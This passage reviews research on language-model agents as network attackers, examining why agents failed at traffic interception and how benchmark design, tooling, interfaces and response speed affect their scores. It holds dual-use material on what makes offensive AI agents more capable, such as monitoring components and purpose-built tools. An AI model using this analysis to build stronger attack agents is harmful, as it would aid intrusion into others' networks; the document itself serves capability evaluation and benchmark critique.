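A single failed attempt is weak evidence, because a system that succeeds half the time will also fail half the time. Ten failures in a row are stronger evidence, but a system with a true success rate of 25% would still fail ten times in a row about once in 18 tries. If each of the six systems made one attempt, their failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%, by the usual 5% standard. Even that calculation probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the systems as equally able and independent when four of them share a model. The footnote's word "consistently" suggests that there was more than one attempt, but the footnote does not give the number.

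Two months before the interception result appeared, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) set out a checklist for judging such results. One basic requirement is that an agent should be able to complete a task if, and only if, it has the skill the task is meant to measure. If agents keep failing at an easy task, the task itself may be impossible. The checklist recommends an automatic solver to show that the task can be done, comparisons against suitable baselines, and tests of statistical significance.

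In OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed. The broken tasks lowered the best openly available agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. This made the agent look less capable than it was, and no one could have detected the problem from the score alone.

An interception test is especially easy to set up wrongly because it needs more than a vulnerable machine. An agent can't capture a Telnet password unless somebody logs in over Telnet during the test, on a network where the agent's machine can reach the traffic. Practice machines usually don't come with a second party who logs in at intervals. Huang and colleagues mention clients and captured credentials, so some of their tests did have such traffic. But without a comparison run by a script or a human,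 nothing shows that an agent could have completed the task.

Lovelace and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by counting a trial only if the target worked as intended and the run ended because of the agent's own behaviour. They excluded crashes, misconfigured machines and refusals by the model's provider. Refusals could matter here, since a chat model may decline to help with an attack. The 2025 paper does not list refusal among its reasons for failure, but its table has nothing specific to interception, so the omission is only weak evidence that refusals played no part.

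None of this makes it likely that the agents were good at interception. The reports of unsuitable actions and missed logins describe real weaknesses, and six scores of zero from systems that did well elsewhere are unlikely to be bad luck alone. But a single score combines the agents' failures with the effect of working protections, and perhaps with faults in the test.

### The monitoring component

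Huang and colleagues tested a component that monitored the network and alerted the agents to changes, and they report that it resolved the interception failure. They tried it only on the three modular systems, where overall completion rose from 25.9% to 30.9% for AutoAttacker, from 41.2% to 46.2% for PentestGPT and from 52.1% to 57.1% for PenHeal.

The researchers do not report a separate interception score with the component in place, and it is hard to estimate one. If the overall score is the plain average of the seven categories, raising interception from 0% to 100% would add 14.3 points. A gain of 5.0 points from interception alone would therefore mean an interception score of 35%, which would be a large improvement but would not solve the problem.

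The plain average of the category scores matches the paper's overall scores for GPT-4 (72.7%), Claude (64.6%) and Gemini (35.9%), but not for the three systems that received the monitoring component. AutoAttacker's category scores average 46.3%, while the paper gives an overall score of 25.9%. PentestGPT's average is 68.6%, compared with an overall score of 41.2%, and PenHeal's is 73.3%, compared with 52.1%. The researchers may have given some categories more weight, but they do not mention doing so.

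Weighting the categories unequally doesn't help much. PenHeal scored at least 60% in every category except interception, so interception would need a weight of at least 13% to bring the overall score down to 52.1%. If the other category scores stayed the same, a 5.0-point rise in the overall score would then mean an interception score of no more than 38%.

It is also strange that three systems with such different starting points gained exactly the same amount. Huang and colleagues call the gain an average, so they may have entered one average figure in all three rows. There is another possibility. They tested four other additions, for memory, coordination, tool use and planning, and for each system the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. For AutoAttacker the sum is

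25.9 + 12.3 + 15.6 + 14.1 + 27.1 + 5.0 = 100.0

Five separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce that result for one system, let alone three. The researchers may have added the components one after another until the agents completed everything. In that case, monitoring came last and supplied the final five points, and the agents went from 0% to 100% on interception. But another table presents each addition as a separate experiment, with AutoAttacker plus monitoring alone at 30.9%. Agents that completed every subtask on 14 machines would also surely have been the paper's main result, yet neither its abstract nor its conclusion mentions them. The figures may be estimates of how much of the missing score each addition could account for, rather than measurements of what the agents did.

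The paper's ratings of the agents' abilities suggest that monitoring is only a partial fix. With monitoring, each system's rating for real-time responsiveness rises from low to moderate. AutoAttacker's rating for accurate tool use also rises, so some of its five points may have come from tasks other than interception.

Even with these problems, the result counts against the claim of a fundamental limit. All three modular systems ran on GPT-4 both with and without the component. If the component resolved the failure, GPT-4 could already do the task but the harness had not given it the information it needed. Huang and colleagues come close to this view. When they first present the zeros, they blame a lack of "runtime instrumentation", which belongs to the software around the model. They also list the absence of live traffic tools among the test's limitations. The textual abstraction was therefore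 a feature of this harness rather than of the models.

The explanation based on speed would also be weaker. With monitoring, an agent can learn of a change sooner, but nothing in the paper suggests that monitoring made GPT-4 reply faster. If the agents succeeded with monitoring, they did so with a model that still needed seconds to respond. Monitoring could not have defeated certificate checks either, so any interception it made possible was probably on unprotected connections such as Telnet.

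A language model on its own can't follow events on a network, which may be what the paper means by "fundamental". But it can't scan a network for open ports on its own either, and few people would call that a fundamental limit of language models. Four of the six systems scored 100% on reconnaissance because the harness gave them tools for it.

If the monitoring component did not resolve the failure, the claim of a fundamental limit might still be true, but little evidence would support it. The monitoring experiment was the only one in the paper that varied what the agents could learn about the network as it changed. Without that result, the case for the three causes depends on the list of failures, and a protection or an ordinary mistake can explain most of those.

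## A second benchmark, and whether newer models have been retested

Eleven months before Huang and colleagues posted their result, *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) reported that a language-model agent had failed at a man-in-the-middle attack, one of the benchmark's 33 attack tasks. The agent failed both on its own and with a person guiding it. This is a single task and a single model, but the published details rule out some explanations that the 2025 experiment leaves open.

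### Six network tasks

Each task runs in containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like separate machines on a virtual network. One container is the agent's workstation, with a standard collection of security-testing tools, and at least one other is the target. To succeed, the agent has to find and submit a "flag", a piece of text it can't know in advance. The 2025 paper has no such clear criterion for success at interception.

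Twenty-two of the tasks are exercises like those in introductory security courses, and the other 11 use real, publicly documented vulnerabilities. Six of the exercises concern network security. In four of these, the agent has to find a service on another machine, either SSH, which people use to log in remotely, or SNMP, which administrators use to monitor network equipment. The service runs on either its usual port (a numbered channel) or an unusual one. In the fifth, the agent has to listen passively to network traffic, and in the sixth it has to intercept traffic by ARP spoofing.

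The agent ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each step the model summarized its progress, wrote a thought about what to do next and chose one action, which the harness carried out. The agent could run any command on the workstation. Gioacchini and colleagues allowed it 30 steps for each exercise and 60 for each real vulnerability. They set the temperature to 0, compared with 0.8 in the 2025 test.

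The agent solved 7 of the 33 tasks, including three of the six on network security. It found the SSH service on both ports, although its scanning method took about an hour. It also solved the listening task, using a script it had written to capture the traffic. It found neither SNMP service. In the interception task, it identified its target machines but got no further.

The listening result shows that two of the weaknesses the 2025 paper used to explain the failures were not common to all agents of that generation. Huang and colleagues blamed a lack of low-level agency, but this agent wrote a program to handle packets for it. Their models also overlooked readable passwords in traffic that had already been captured, whereas GPT-4o extracted the flag from the traffic it captured. Listening is easier, though, because the agent did not first have to get into the path between two other machines.

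### One milestone out of four

Gioacchini and colleagues also measured how far the agent got in the tasks it failed. They divided each task into milestones, such as finding the target machine, and calculated a progress rate:

progress rate = milestones reached ÷ milestones in the task

GPT-4o powered the agent and also checked its logs against the milestones, though the researchers could correct its mistakes by hand. This self-grading affects only the partial scores, because success depends on the flag.

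For the three network tasks that the unaided agent failed, the paper gives an average progress rate of 0.08, a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.25. The individual scores follow from these figures. Each of the three tasks has four milestones, so progress can rise only in steps of 0.25. One task must have scored 0 and another 0.25. If the remaining task had also scored 0.25, the average would have been 0.17, so it must have scored 0:

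(0 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.08

The 0.25 almost certainly belongs to the interception task, where the agent identified its targets, and the zeros to the two SNMP tasks. (The zeros are a little odd, because Gioacchini and colleagues also write that the agent found the target machines and their services in every test.)

The agent scored 0.25 for reaching one milestone, finding machines on a network, which it also did in tasks that had nothing to do with interception. It never got into the path of the traffic. Milestones count equally however hard they are, so the score does not mean that the agent was a quarter of the way to being able to intercept traffic.

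Finding an SNMP service requires no quick reactions and no view of live traffic, because the service stays where it is while the agent looks for it. GPT-4o still made less measurable progress on the two SNMP tasks, where it scored zero, than on interception. Some of its trouble with networks evidently had causes other than how fast they change.

### Failing with help

In a second version of the experiment, a person broke each task into smaller ones and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each one by itself and reported back, and the person decided what it should try next. The person could also point out a mistake and tell the agent to correct it.

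With this help, the agent solved 21 of the 33 tasks instead of 7, and 8 of the 11 real vulnerabilities instead of one. In network security it gained only one task, the SNMP service on its usual port. It still failed to find the SNMP service on an unusual port and still failed at interception. The average, minimum and maximum progress rates for these two failures are all 0.25, so the guided agent reached one of the four interception milestones, the same as before.

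The published version of *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that this arrangement assumes the person already knows the vulnerability, so that person could have given the agent the whole plan. This makes poor planning a less likely cause of the failure and suggests that the agent had trouble carrying out the steps or telling whether they had worked. The paper covers the guided interception attempt in only one sentence and does not describe what the person suggested or what the agent tried.

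The interception task needed only a short plan in any case. For each task, the researchers list the number of commands in one efficient solution. Interception takes four, compared with up to 16 for the other exercises and 9 to 19 for the real vulnerabilities. Only two tasks in the benchmark have a shorter solution, and the agent solved both.

### Whether a protection could explain it

Static address tables, encrypted lookups and certificate checks blocked many of the attempts in the 2025 test. Gioacchini and colleagues don't mention any of these defenses when they describe their interception task. They summarize it as a man-in-the-middle attack with "ARP poisoning", another name for ARP spoofing.

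A short description could omit a protection, but the benchmark's own solution is better evidence. It relies on ARP spoofing, so a static ARP table that defeated spoofing would have defeated the solution too. If the traffic was encrypted, the solution's four commands must still have been enough to get the flag. If the solution works, a protection could have made the task harder for the agent, but not impossible. Zhu and colleagues found broken tasks in benchmarks, though, so the solution can't be assumed to work.

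The solution also weakens the explanation based on speed. In the published version, Gioacchini and colleagues compare the exercises to very simple competition problems that people can easily solve with automated tools already on the workstation. Such a tool does the fast work for the agent. The agent was also limited by the number of steps, not by time, and an hour-long scan did not stop it from solving the SSH tasks.

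That leaves the model and its harness. The researchers acknowledge that the harness was simple, with no planning algorithm or outside source of knowledge. The model also made many ordinary mistakes on other tasks. When it had found the right way to attack a real vulnerability, it set the attack up incorrectly 40% of the time. In one web task, the guided agent kept repeating an attack meant for a different kind of database query. Similar mistakes, rather than a special limit on what language models can do in a changing network, could explain the interception failure, but neither version of the paper shows that they did.

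### How much one failure can show

Even at a temperature of 0, the agent's results varied. To measure this, Gioacchini and colleagues ran two other tasks ten times each. The agent solved the easier one every time, but took from 2 to 14 steps to get into the target machine. In the harder one, it noticed the weakness in only 30% of the runs. They did not repeat the interception task in this way.

If the unaided and guided agents each made one attempt, with the same chance of success, their two failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, by the same 5% standard as before. That figure is an upper limit, not a sign that GPT-4o was probably good at interception. The agent got stuck at the same early milestone both times, which looks more like a consistent weakness than bad luck, but there were too few attempts to establish that. The researchers also warn that the benchmark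 may lack the statistical power for detailed comparisons between kinds of vulnerability.

The interception result also covers only GPT-4o. The researchers compared eight models, but only on the easiest access-control task, with five runs each. GPT-4o succeeded every time, DeepSeek-V3 three times, and GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1 twice each. The other four never succeeded, though not always because they lacked the skill. OpenAI's o1-preview failed mainly because its safeguards prevented it from helping with attacks. GPT-4o mini completed 55% of the intermediate steps but failed because it couldn't keep to the output format that the harness required.

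Together, the two studies cover interception attempts by GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding GPT-4o and a task that ordinary tools can solve makes the 2025 result more believable as a finding about agents of that period, but gives little support to Huang and colleagues' explanation.

### Targets behind a firewall

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents directly against working defences. It put vulnerable websites behind three web application firewalls, which inspect the requests sent to a site and block those that look like attacks. The firewalls were ModSecurity with the OWASP Core Rule Set, Naxsi and Coraza. All seven models scored zero on these targets, with up to five attempts at each. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 41% of the single targets without a firewall.

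These firewalls protect a website against malicious requests, but not against interception by a machine between the site and its visitors. The result is still a useful parallel to the certificate checks, because Liu and colleagues chose up-to-date firewalls with no publicly known vulnerabilities. To succeed, a model had to discover a new way past one, which most human testers would also fail to do.

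### Scores since then

Newer systems have done much better on AutoPenBench as a whole. *xOffense* (Phung, Le and colleagues, September 2025) reported that a version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 24 of the 33 tasks. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reported the same total for Kimi K2.5, with up to 16 attempts at each task. Three other models solved between 20 and 22.

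| Model | Reported | All 33 tasks | Six network tasks | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alone | October 2024 | 7 | 3 | Failed |
| GPT-4o, with a person's guidance | October 2024 | 21 | 4 | Failed |
| Adapted Qwen3-32B | September 2025 | 24 | 5 | Not given separately |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24 | Not given separately | Not given separately |

Phung and colleagues' system solved five of the six network tasks, but they report results only by category, so the unsolved task could be interception or something else. The guided GPT-4o agent had failed two network tasks, interception and the SNMP service on an unusual port. Phung and colleagues' system must have solved at least one of those two.

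Their figures for intermediate goals don't show which one. For example, they count 38 completed goals in the cryptography tasks, but the benchmark paper lists only 29 command-based milestones. The two papers must divide the tasks differently, and one set of numbers can't be derived from the other.

Fan and colleagues provide even less information, because their detailed results give totals for the benchmark but no scores for individual tasks. The two successful AutoPenBench runs they present as case studies are both attacks on websites. Their table of computing costs covers 29 tasks, although they score the models out of 33. They may have left the other four out of the cost figures, or those tasks may never have run, and interception could be among them.

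They also ran the benchmark's original agent design with newer models, which is closer to a direct retest. It solved 14 tasks with Kimi K2.5, 12 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 9 each with MiniMax M2.5 and a larger Qwen3 model. With GPT-4o, it had solved 7. Part of this modest improvement may come from extra attempts, since the newer models had up to four at each task. Upgrading only the model clearly helped less than also changing the rest of the system, but again the totals do not show the results on the interception task.

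The guided GPT-4o agent solved 21 tasks but failed this one, which has a four-command solution. A total of 24 is therefore poor evidence that a system can solve it. A separate score for this task would be much better evidence, but neither of the newer papers provides one.

The models that failed in the 2024 and 2025 experiments were released between March 2023 and early 2025, and scores in this field go out of date quickly. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 serious vulnerabilities in web applications, Fan and colleagues list a best single-attempt score of 8% in March 2025 for agents that had no description of the vulnerability. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used only 34 of the tasks and an early version of the benchmark with known grading faults. Skill at attacking websites also may not carry over to interception. Still, because scores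 on a related kind of task changed so much in eleven months, a score of zero for GPT-4 or GPT-4o is not a sound basis for predicting how a late-2026 model would do.

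## Experiments that change what an agent can see and do on a network

The first two causes that Huang and colleagues proposed are textual abstraction and a lack of low-level agency. If these hold agents back, the same model should do better when it sees the network differently or has other ways to act on it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 made such changes. None of them includes an interception task, so they test the explanation and not the 2025 result itself.

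### What is lost when packets become text

*Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from other agents, warns that "some information may be lost" because a language model receives descriptions of objects and states instead of sensing them. How much is lost depends on the program that writes the description.

Text can preserve the order and timing of packets. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (2025) describes software that turns recorded traffic into one text record per packet, which includes the packet's time, place in the sequence, size and main header fields. The ARP table in the printer example had no times only because the command that printed it doesn't include them.

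To save space, the same software removes packet contents that it treats as hard to interpret, including the raw data of TCP, the protocol that carries most web and login traffic. That makes sense for an overview of what devices are doing, but a similar rule could delete a Telnet password, which also travels as TCP data. Telnet also often sends each typed character in its own packet, so a password can be spread over many lines even in a complete listing.

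An agent can also lose its own intermediate results. It may run a program that sorts a recording into separate connections, but when the program ends, the sorted data disappear from memory and only the printed output remains in the prompt. To answer a second question, the agent has to run the program again or rely on that output.

Then there is volume. Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?*, gave four open-weight models ordinary traffic as text and asked 19 questions about it, three of them on ARP. They filled half, three quarters or all of the space each model had for input. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 60% of the questions fully correctly at half capacity and 39% at full capacity. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 20% to 9.5%. (The two aren't directly comparable, because Llama's larger capacity meant that it received about five times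 as many packets.)

The models were fairly good at finding an address in the text but bad at counting packets and following events across several packets. They sometimes reported that a connection had been completed when the other machine had refused it.

The researchers then gave the models only the header fields of the protocol relevant to each question. This shortened the text by about 60% and improved the answers overall in 11 of 12 comparisons. At full capacity, Llama 70B's completely wrong answers fell from 65% to 38%, but its fully correct answers rose only from 9.5% to 12.6%. Filtering also caused problems. The TCP version left out the internet addresses needed to tell apart two connections that use the same ports. When the traffic contained no packets of the relevant protocol, three of the four models often answered with the column headings of the empty table, or with invented values,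 instead of "none".

These models date from 2024 and had to answer by reading alone. Gosálvez-White and colleagues computed the correct answers with short programs, which can easily count packets. An agent that can write and run such a program doesn't have to count by reading, so the study shows the limits of a model without tools more than those of an agent.

### Reading a recorded attack

A recorded attack doesn't change while an agent reads it, so slow reactions can't explain a failure to understand it. *CFA-Bench* (De Santis et al., 2025) tested agents on recordings of 20 attacks against 13 kinds of server software. Each agent had to identify the software under attack, decide whether it was vulnerable and whether the attack had succeeded, and name the exact vulnerability. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers repeated each analysis three times.

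The agents could search the web and use a tool that returned the contents of one packet at a time. They were limited to 50 steps, so they could open at most 50 packets this way. Only six of the 20 recordings had 50 packets or fewer, and the longest had 9,978.

The best agent identified the software in 42.3% of cases and the exact vulnerability in 14.3%. In 42.8% of cases, it correctly judged whether the software was vulnerable. Always answering "yes" would have scored 80%, because the software was vulnerable in 16 of the 20 attacks. Part of the shortfall comes from analyses that ran out of space for text, which counted as wrong.

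The scores for judging whether the attack had succeeded look too unreliable to use, because one row of the table seems to be a copy of another. The scores for the three agent designs are 13.3%, 23.5% and 17.3%, and the average numbers of steps are 13.3, 23.3 and 17.3.

De Santis and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the harness. In the simplest design, the agent chose an action and read the result. The second design added a running summary, and the third also separated reasoning from the choice of action. The agent identified the software in 42.3% of cases with the first design, 37.5% with the second, and 22.5% with the third.

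The researchers never varied the packet-reading tool, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure came from it. The tool may have contributed, because GPT-4o solved AutoPenBench's listening task with its own capture script, which let it choose how to view the packets.

### Knowing about an attack and finding it in the data

A model that can describe an attack may still fail to recognize it in packets. *NetAgent* (Fu, Song and Gao, October 2026) calls this a "semantic gap". For example, an infected computer often contacts the attacker's server at regular intervals, and any large model can explain this. But finding the pattern in a recording requires calculating the sizes and intervals of thousands of packets. Fu and colleagues gave five major models traffic with 1,000 such connections. None of the models identified more than three, and they reported attacks that weren't there.

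NetAgent, a system for defenders, turns each connection into a row of more than 50 measurements, such as the average packet size and the time between packets. It also has 157 analysis tools and rules that link types of attack to particular measurements. It keeps results in memory from one step to the next.

Fu and colleagues score it by *F*₁, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of attacks found:

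*F*₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

With GPT-5.5 as its model, NetAgent scored 99.95% at detecting web attacks in a widely used public dataset. The researchers then removed one component at a time. When tools had to pass their results through the model as text, instead of keeping them in memory, the score fell by 26.6 points. Replacing the system's structured long-term memory with plain notes lowered the score by 35.6 points. Removing the rules lowered it by 5.4 points if the agent could still use trained classifiers, but by 68.9 points if it couldn't.

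So the form in which the model received information mattered a lot, but good tools were not enough. Fu and colleagues gave the same tools to GPT-5.5 in a simple loop, and it scored below 50% on three of the nine kinds of task. It typically ran no more than three tools before drawing a conclusion. The choice of model mattered too, at least for some of the work. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a much smaller Qwen model lowered the score by 17.5 points in the component that makes the final judgement, but by only 0.06 points in the one that writes code.

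The high scores are not mainly evidence of how well GPT-5.5 reasons about traffic. For each task, the researchers gave the measurements used by the best rival system to a simple classifier with no language model, and it came within two points of the best result. They also state that NetAgent doesn't work in real time.

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models given the same text could detect software tools that do their normal job but secretly send malicious traffic. Each model received a chronological list of network events, one per line. About 95% of the cases were malicious, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious cases detected and the share of harmless cases cleared. A detector that flags everything scores 0.5.

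GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, both far newer than the models in the 2025 experiment, scored 0.76 and 0.78. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.445 before training on examples of such traffic and 0.987 afterward. The text therefore contained nearly all the information needed, and the large models failed to use it. Yuan and colleagues found that each of four large models mistook 23 to 28% of the harmless tools for ARP scans of the network. The traffic contained routine ARP requests, which the models apparently treated as unusual.

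The small model had an advantage in this comparison because the large ones had no examples to learn from. But it also detected three kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, with *F*₁ scores between 0.95 and 0.98.

### The same models with a shell and with better tools

In *CritBench*, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) changed the tools and kept the models the same. Their benchmark, published in April, has 81 security tasks on the networks of electrical substations. Thirty use configuration files, 30 use recorded traffic and 21 use live systems, which are software copies of substation devices running in isolation.

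Five models attempted the tasks in two conditions. In one, they relied almost entirely on a general shell, where an agent types commands and reads the output. In the other, they also had tools built to handle the substation protocols and return structured results.

| Model | Files: shell | Files: tools | Recordings: shell | Recordings: tools | Live: shell | Live: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
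| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 94.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 96.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 97.4% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 96.1% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 79.1% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

With only a shell, GPT-5.1 did much worse on live systems than on files, as the explanation based on text and agency would predict. With the tools, its live score rose from 60.1% to 98.1%, higher than its score on files. Qwen3.5's live score more than tripled. On average, the tools added 38 points on live systems, 15 on files and 7 on recordings.

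The tools didn't always help. Qwen3.5's score on recordings fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and GPT-5.1's score on files fell by one point. Qwen3.5's drop amounts to one task out of 30, which could easily be chance.

Keppler and colleagues attribute the improvement to structured output and fewer guessed commands. In their logs, MiniMax and Qwen3.5 also repeated themselves when a tool returned unfamiliar binary data or failed without an error message. A person would also struggle with such poor feedback.

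The tools, though, simultaneously changed what the models saw, gave them new ways to act, and supplied knowledge of the protocols that they would otherwise have had to work out. The benchmark can't show which of these changes mattered most. None of its 81 tasks tests interception, so it also can't show how far the results carry over to it. A model has probably read far less about the specialized substation protocols than about ARP or Telnet.

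The paper's commentary also doesn't fully match its table. It says agents consistently fail at parts of the live work, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 98.1% unless it refers to runs with and without the tools together. It gives overall success rates of 77.8% with the tools and 58.1% without them, but the five models' combined scores in the table average 83.4% and 65.3%. The improvement is similar in both cases, at 19.7 and 18.1 percentage points.

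### Less direct control, better results

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, September 2026) found that agents did better when they were moved further from the details of the network. If agents fail because they lack low-level agency, this should have made them worse. However, the study tested network management rather than attacks, and it had few runs.

In one experiment, agents configured an emulated network of about 25 machines that already carried other customers' services. The researchers kept the model, instructions, step limit and available information the same, and changed only how the agent could act. At the lowest level, it had a raw shell on each device. A middle level restricted its commands and let it restore an earlier configuration. At the highest level they tested, the agent described the service it wanted in a fixed format, and software worked out the changes on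 each device, checked them and undid them if something went wrong.

In the main comparison, the agent had to update the network of a customer with 25 sites by adding two sites, moving two and removing one. With the raw shell it failed all six times. With the service requests it succeeded all six times. If the two interfaces were equally good, the probability that all six pairs of runs would favour the same one is

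2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.031

The raw-shell agent set up about 85% of the required connections every time, but reached the 40-step limit without finishing. The other agent needed three steps and used about 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 375,000 for the raw-shell agent.

In a simpler task, setting up a new service, agents using the raw shell succeeded in 4 of 20 runs. Agents using the middle-level interface succeeded in 7, or in 11 when the researchers blocked certain harmful commands. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers disrupted the network by dropping packets and cutting off machines, agents using the raw shell failed in all four runs, while those using service requests succeeded in all four. No agent damaged another customer's service. Bracciale and colleagues credit this to how the network separated customers, not to any interface.

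The paper describes the study as a pilot and acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of the several advantages the agent with service requests had. These were a simpler format, automatic checks, a control channel that the faults didn't affect, and all the engineering in the underlying software. A service-request interface also can't express anything its designers didn't plan for, so it might work very well for adding a customer's site but be useless for an unusual repair.

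*ANI-Gamut* varied what the agent could do. Bracciale and colleagues point to another benchmark, OperAID, for the effect of what an agent can see. In OperAID, an agent repairs faults in the core of a 5G phone network. Its success rate rose from 11% to 61% when it received tools for observing the system, while the ways it could act stayed the same. Success in security tests similarly depends on the interface. According to *Incalmo* (2025), none of ten models succeeded in any of ten test networks without a layer of high-level tasks.

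### A limit of the model or of the interface

Language models may be limited by their reliance on text, which would always put agents built on them at a disadvantage on a live network. Alternatively, the zero scores in the 2025 test may be due more to the agents' poor interface than to the models.

*CritBench* contradicts the strong version of the first reading, which is that agents with a shell failed because they worked in text. GPT-5.1 received and produced text in both conditions, yet the tools brought its score on live systems close to 100%. The successful agent in *ANI-Gamut* was also text-only.

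The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that some text is a bad way to present a network, particularly long packet listings that require the reader to count, calculate or remember. The results of Gosálvez-White and colleagues support this, as do the 1,000 connections that five models almost entirely missed. But software can do the counting and print the answer, so this evidence favours the second reading.

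The agents did worst when they handled low-level network details themselves instead of leaving them to ordinary software. The agent in *ANI-Gamut* did best when it was furthest from those details. An interception needs something that can handle packets directly, but these results give little reason to think it has to be the language model.

The second reading also has a weakness, because a shell is a very general interface. If the necessary software is installed, a skilled person can use a shell to build most of what a purpose-built tool provides. GPT-4o did this on a small scale when it wrote its capture script. So if an agent fails with a shell but succeeds with better tools, the interface limited it, but it also couldn't make up for that limit by itself.

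Models given the same interface also differed a great deal. In *CritBench*, GPT-5.1 with only a shell scored 60.1% on live systems, slightly more than GPT-5 nano did with all the tools. Better models needing less help can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano beat Qwen3.5 and MiniMax on live systems when all three had only a shell, although it did far worse than either on files and recordings. The paper doesn't explain this reversal.

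The results from *ShieldNet* don't fit either reading well. The text was adequate and every model had the same interface, yet two of the best models available misread routine traffic that a tiny trained model understood. They lacked experience with ordinary networks, which training could fix. Their failure may be the closest parallel to the Telnet runs in the 2025 test. The agents in those runs made the opposite mistake, overlooking a readable password, but in both cases the models couldn't tell what was normal.

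On balance, the evidence suggests that the interface is the main reason agents with a plain shell do badly on live networks, and that the model's skill determines how much help they need. The evidence is weaker for interception. The guided GPT-4o agent in AutoPenBench failed at interception even though its workstation had standard security tools, so providing suitable software is clearly not enough to give a model an interface it can use well.

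None of these studies tests the third proposed cause, slow reactions. The files and recordings never changed, and the live systems in *CritBench* mostly responded to the agent's actions. Even in the disrupted network of *ANI-Gamut*, the agent had a limit on its steps but no deadline for its next reply.

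## Agents in environments that change while the model is computing

Huang and colleagues proposed, as a third cause, that language-model agents have trouble doing several things at once and responding in under a second. Most current models do have these limitations, but they explain a failure only if the model itself had to respond that fast, and most fast activity on a network doesn't involve a model.

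### Seconds and milliseconds

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) timed an agent running on ChatGPT 5.1 in three kinds of security test. The runs averaged about 15, 38 and 22 seconds, and the model's reasoning took up at least 80% of each average.

An exchange on a local network, meaning one request and its reply, takes milliseconds. If it takes exactly one millisecond, the number of exchanges that could follow one another during 12.09 seconds of reasoning is

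12.09 s ÷ 0.001 s ≈ 12,000

| Average run | Model reasoning | Exchanges at 1 ms each | Exchanges at 10 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.04 s | 12.09 s | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 38.37 s | 33.89 s | 34,000 | 3,400 |
| 22.09 s | 18.97 s | 19,000 | 1,900 |

Each reasoning time may include more than one call to the model, so a single turn could be shorter than that time. But even the five-second turn in the printer example is long enough for 5,000 one-millisecond exchanges.

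A language model can't judge each packet as it passes, because thousands more would be waiting by the time it finished with one. Language models are slow even compared with other software that makes decisions. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple video games, reports that six language models took about 1 to 166 seconds per move. An earlier competition allowed ordinary search programs 0.04 seconds per move.

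But an agent's surroundings can still react quickly. Operating systems answer ARP requests, routers forward packets, and switches with dynamic ARP inspection drop false ARP messages, all as the packets arrive. An administrator may take a minute to decide to turn that inspection on, but the switch then checks every ARP message automatically.

Slowness limits how well an agent can judge a situation that keeps changing, as in the printer example. It does no harm if the relevant facts stay the same for long enough.

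"Real time" loosely covers at least four demands on an agent: acting quickly, noticing that something has happened, keeping its beliefs current, and checking that an action worked. Faster models would help with some of these much more than others.

### Speed, in games that do not wait

Most agent benchmarks pause the environment while the model decides, as *System1-Arena* (2026) points out, so they can't measure how delays affect an agent's performance. Several recent benchmarks keep the environment running.

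*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games: crossing a busy road, Snake, and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced one step whenever the model had generated a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent had no move ready, the game applied a default, such as letting the snake continue straight ahead. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. An agent that answered at every step responded in time but didn't think far enough ahead, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

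In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Pan, Li and colleagues tested models on six games, including Mario and Tetris, both with the game paused while the model responded and with it running. The models received text descriptions of the games, and scores measured progress towards a target on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only chooses from listed options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six games when the games paused, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one game of Snake, a model chose a left turn that was safe in the game state it had received. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667, so it turned one square too late and died.

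Speed alone didn't produce good play either. Of the ten models that choose from listed options, the second-slowest had the best average in the live games, at only 16.62, while the fastest scored 7.42.

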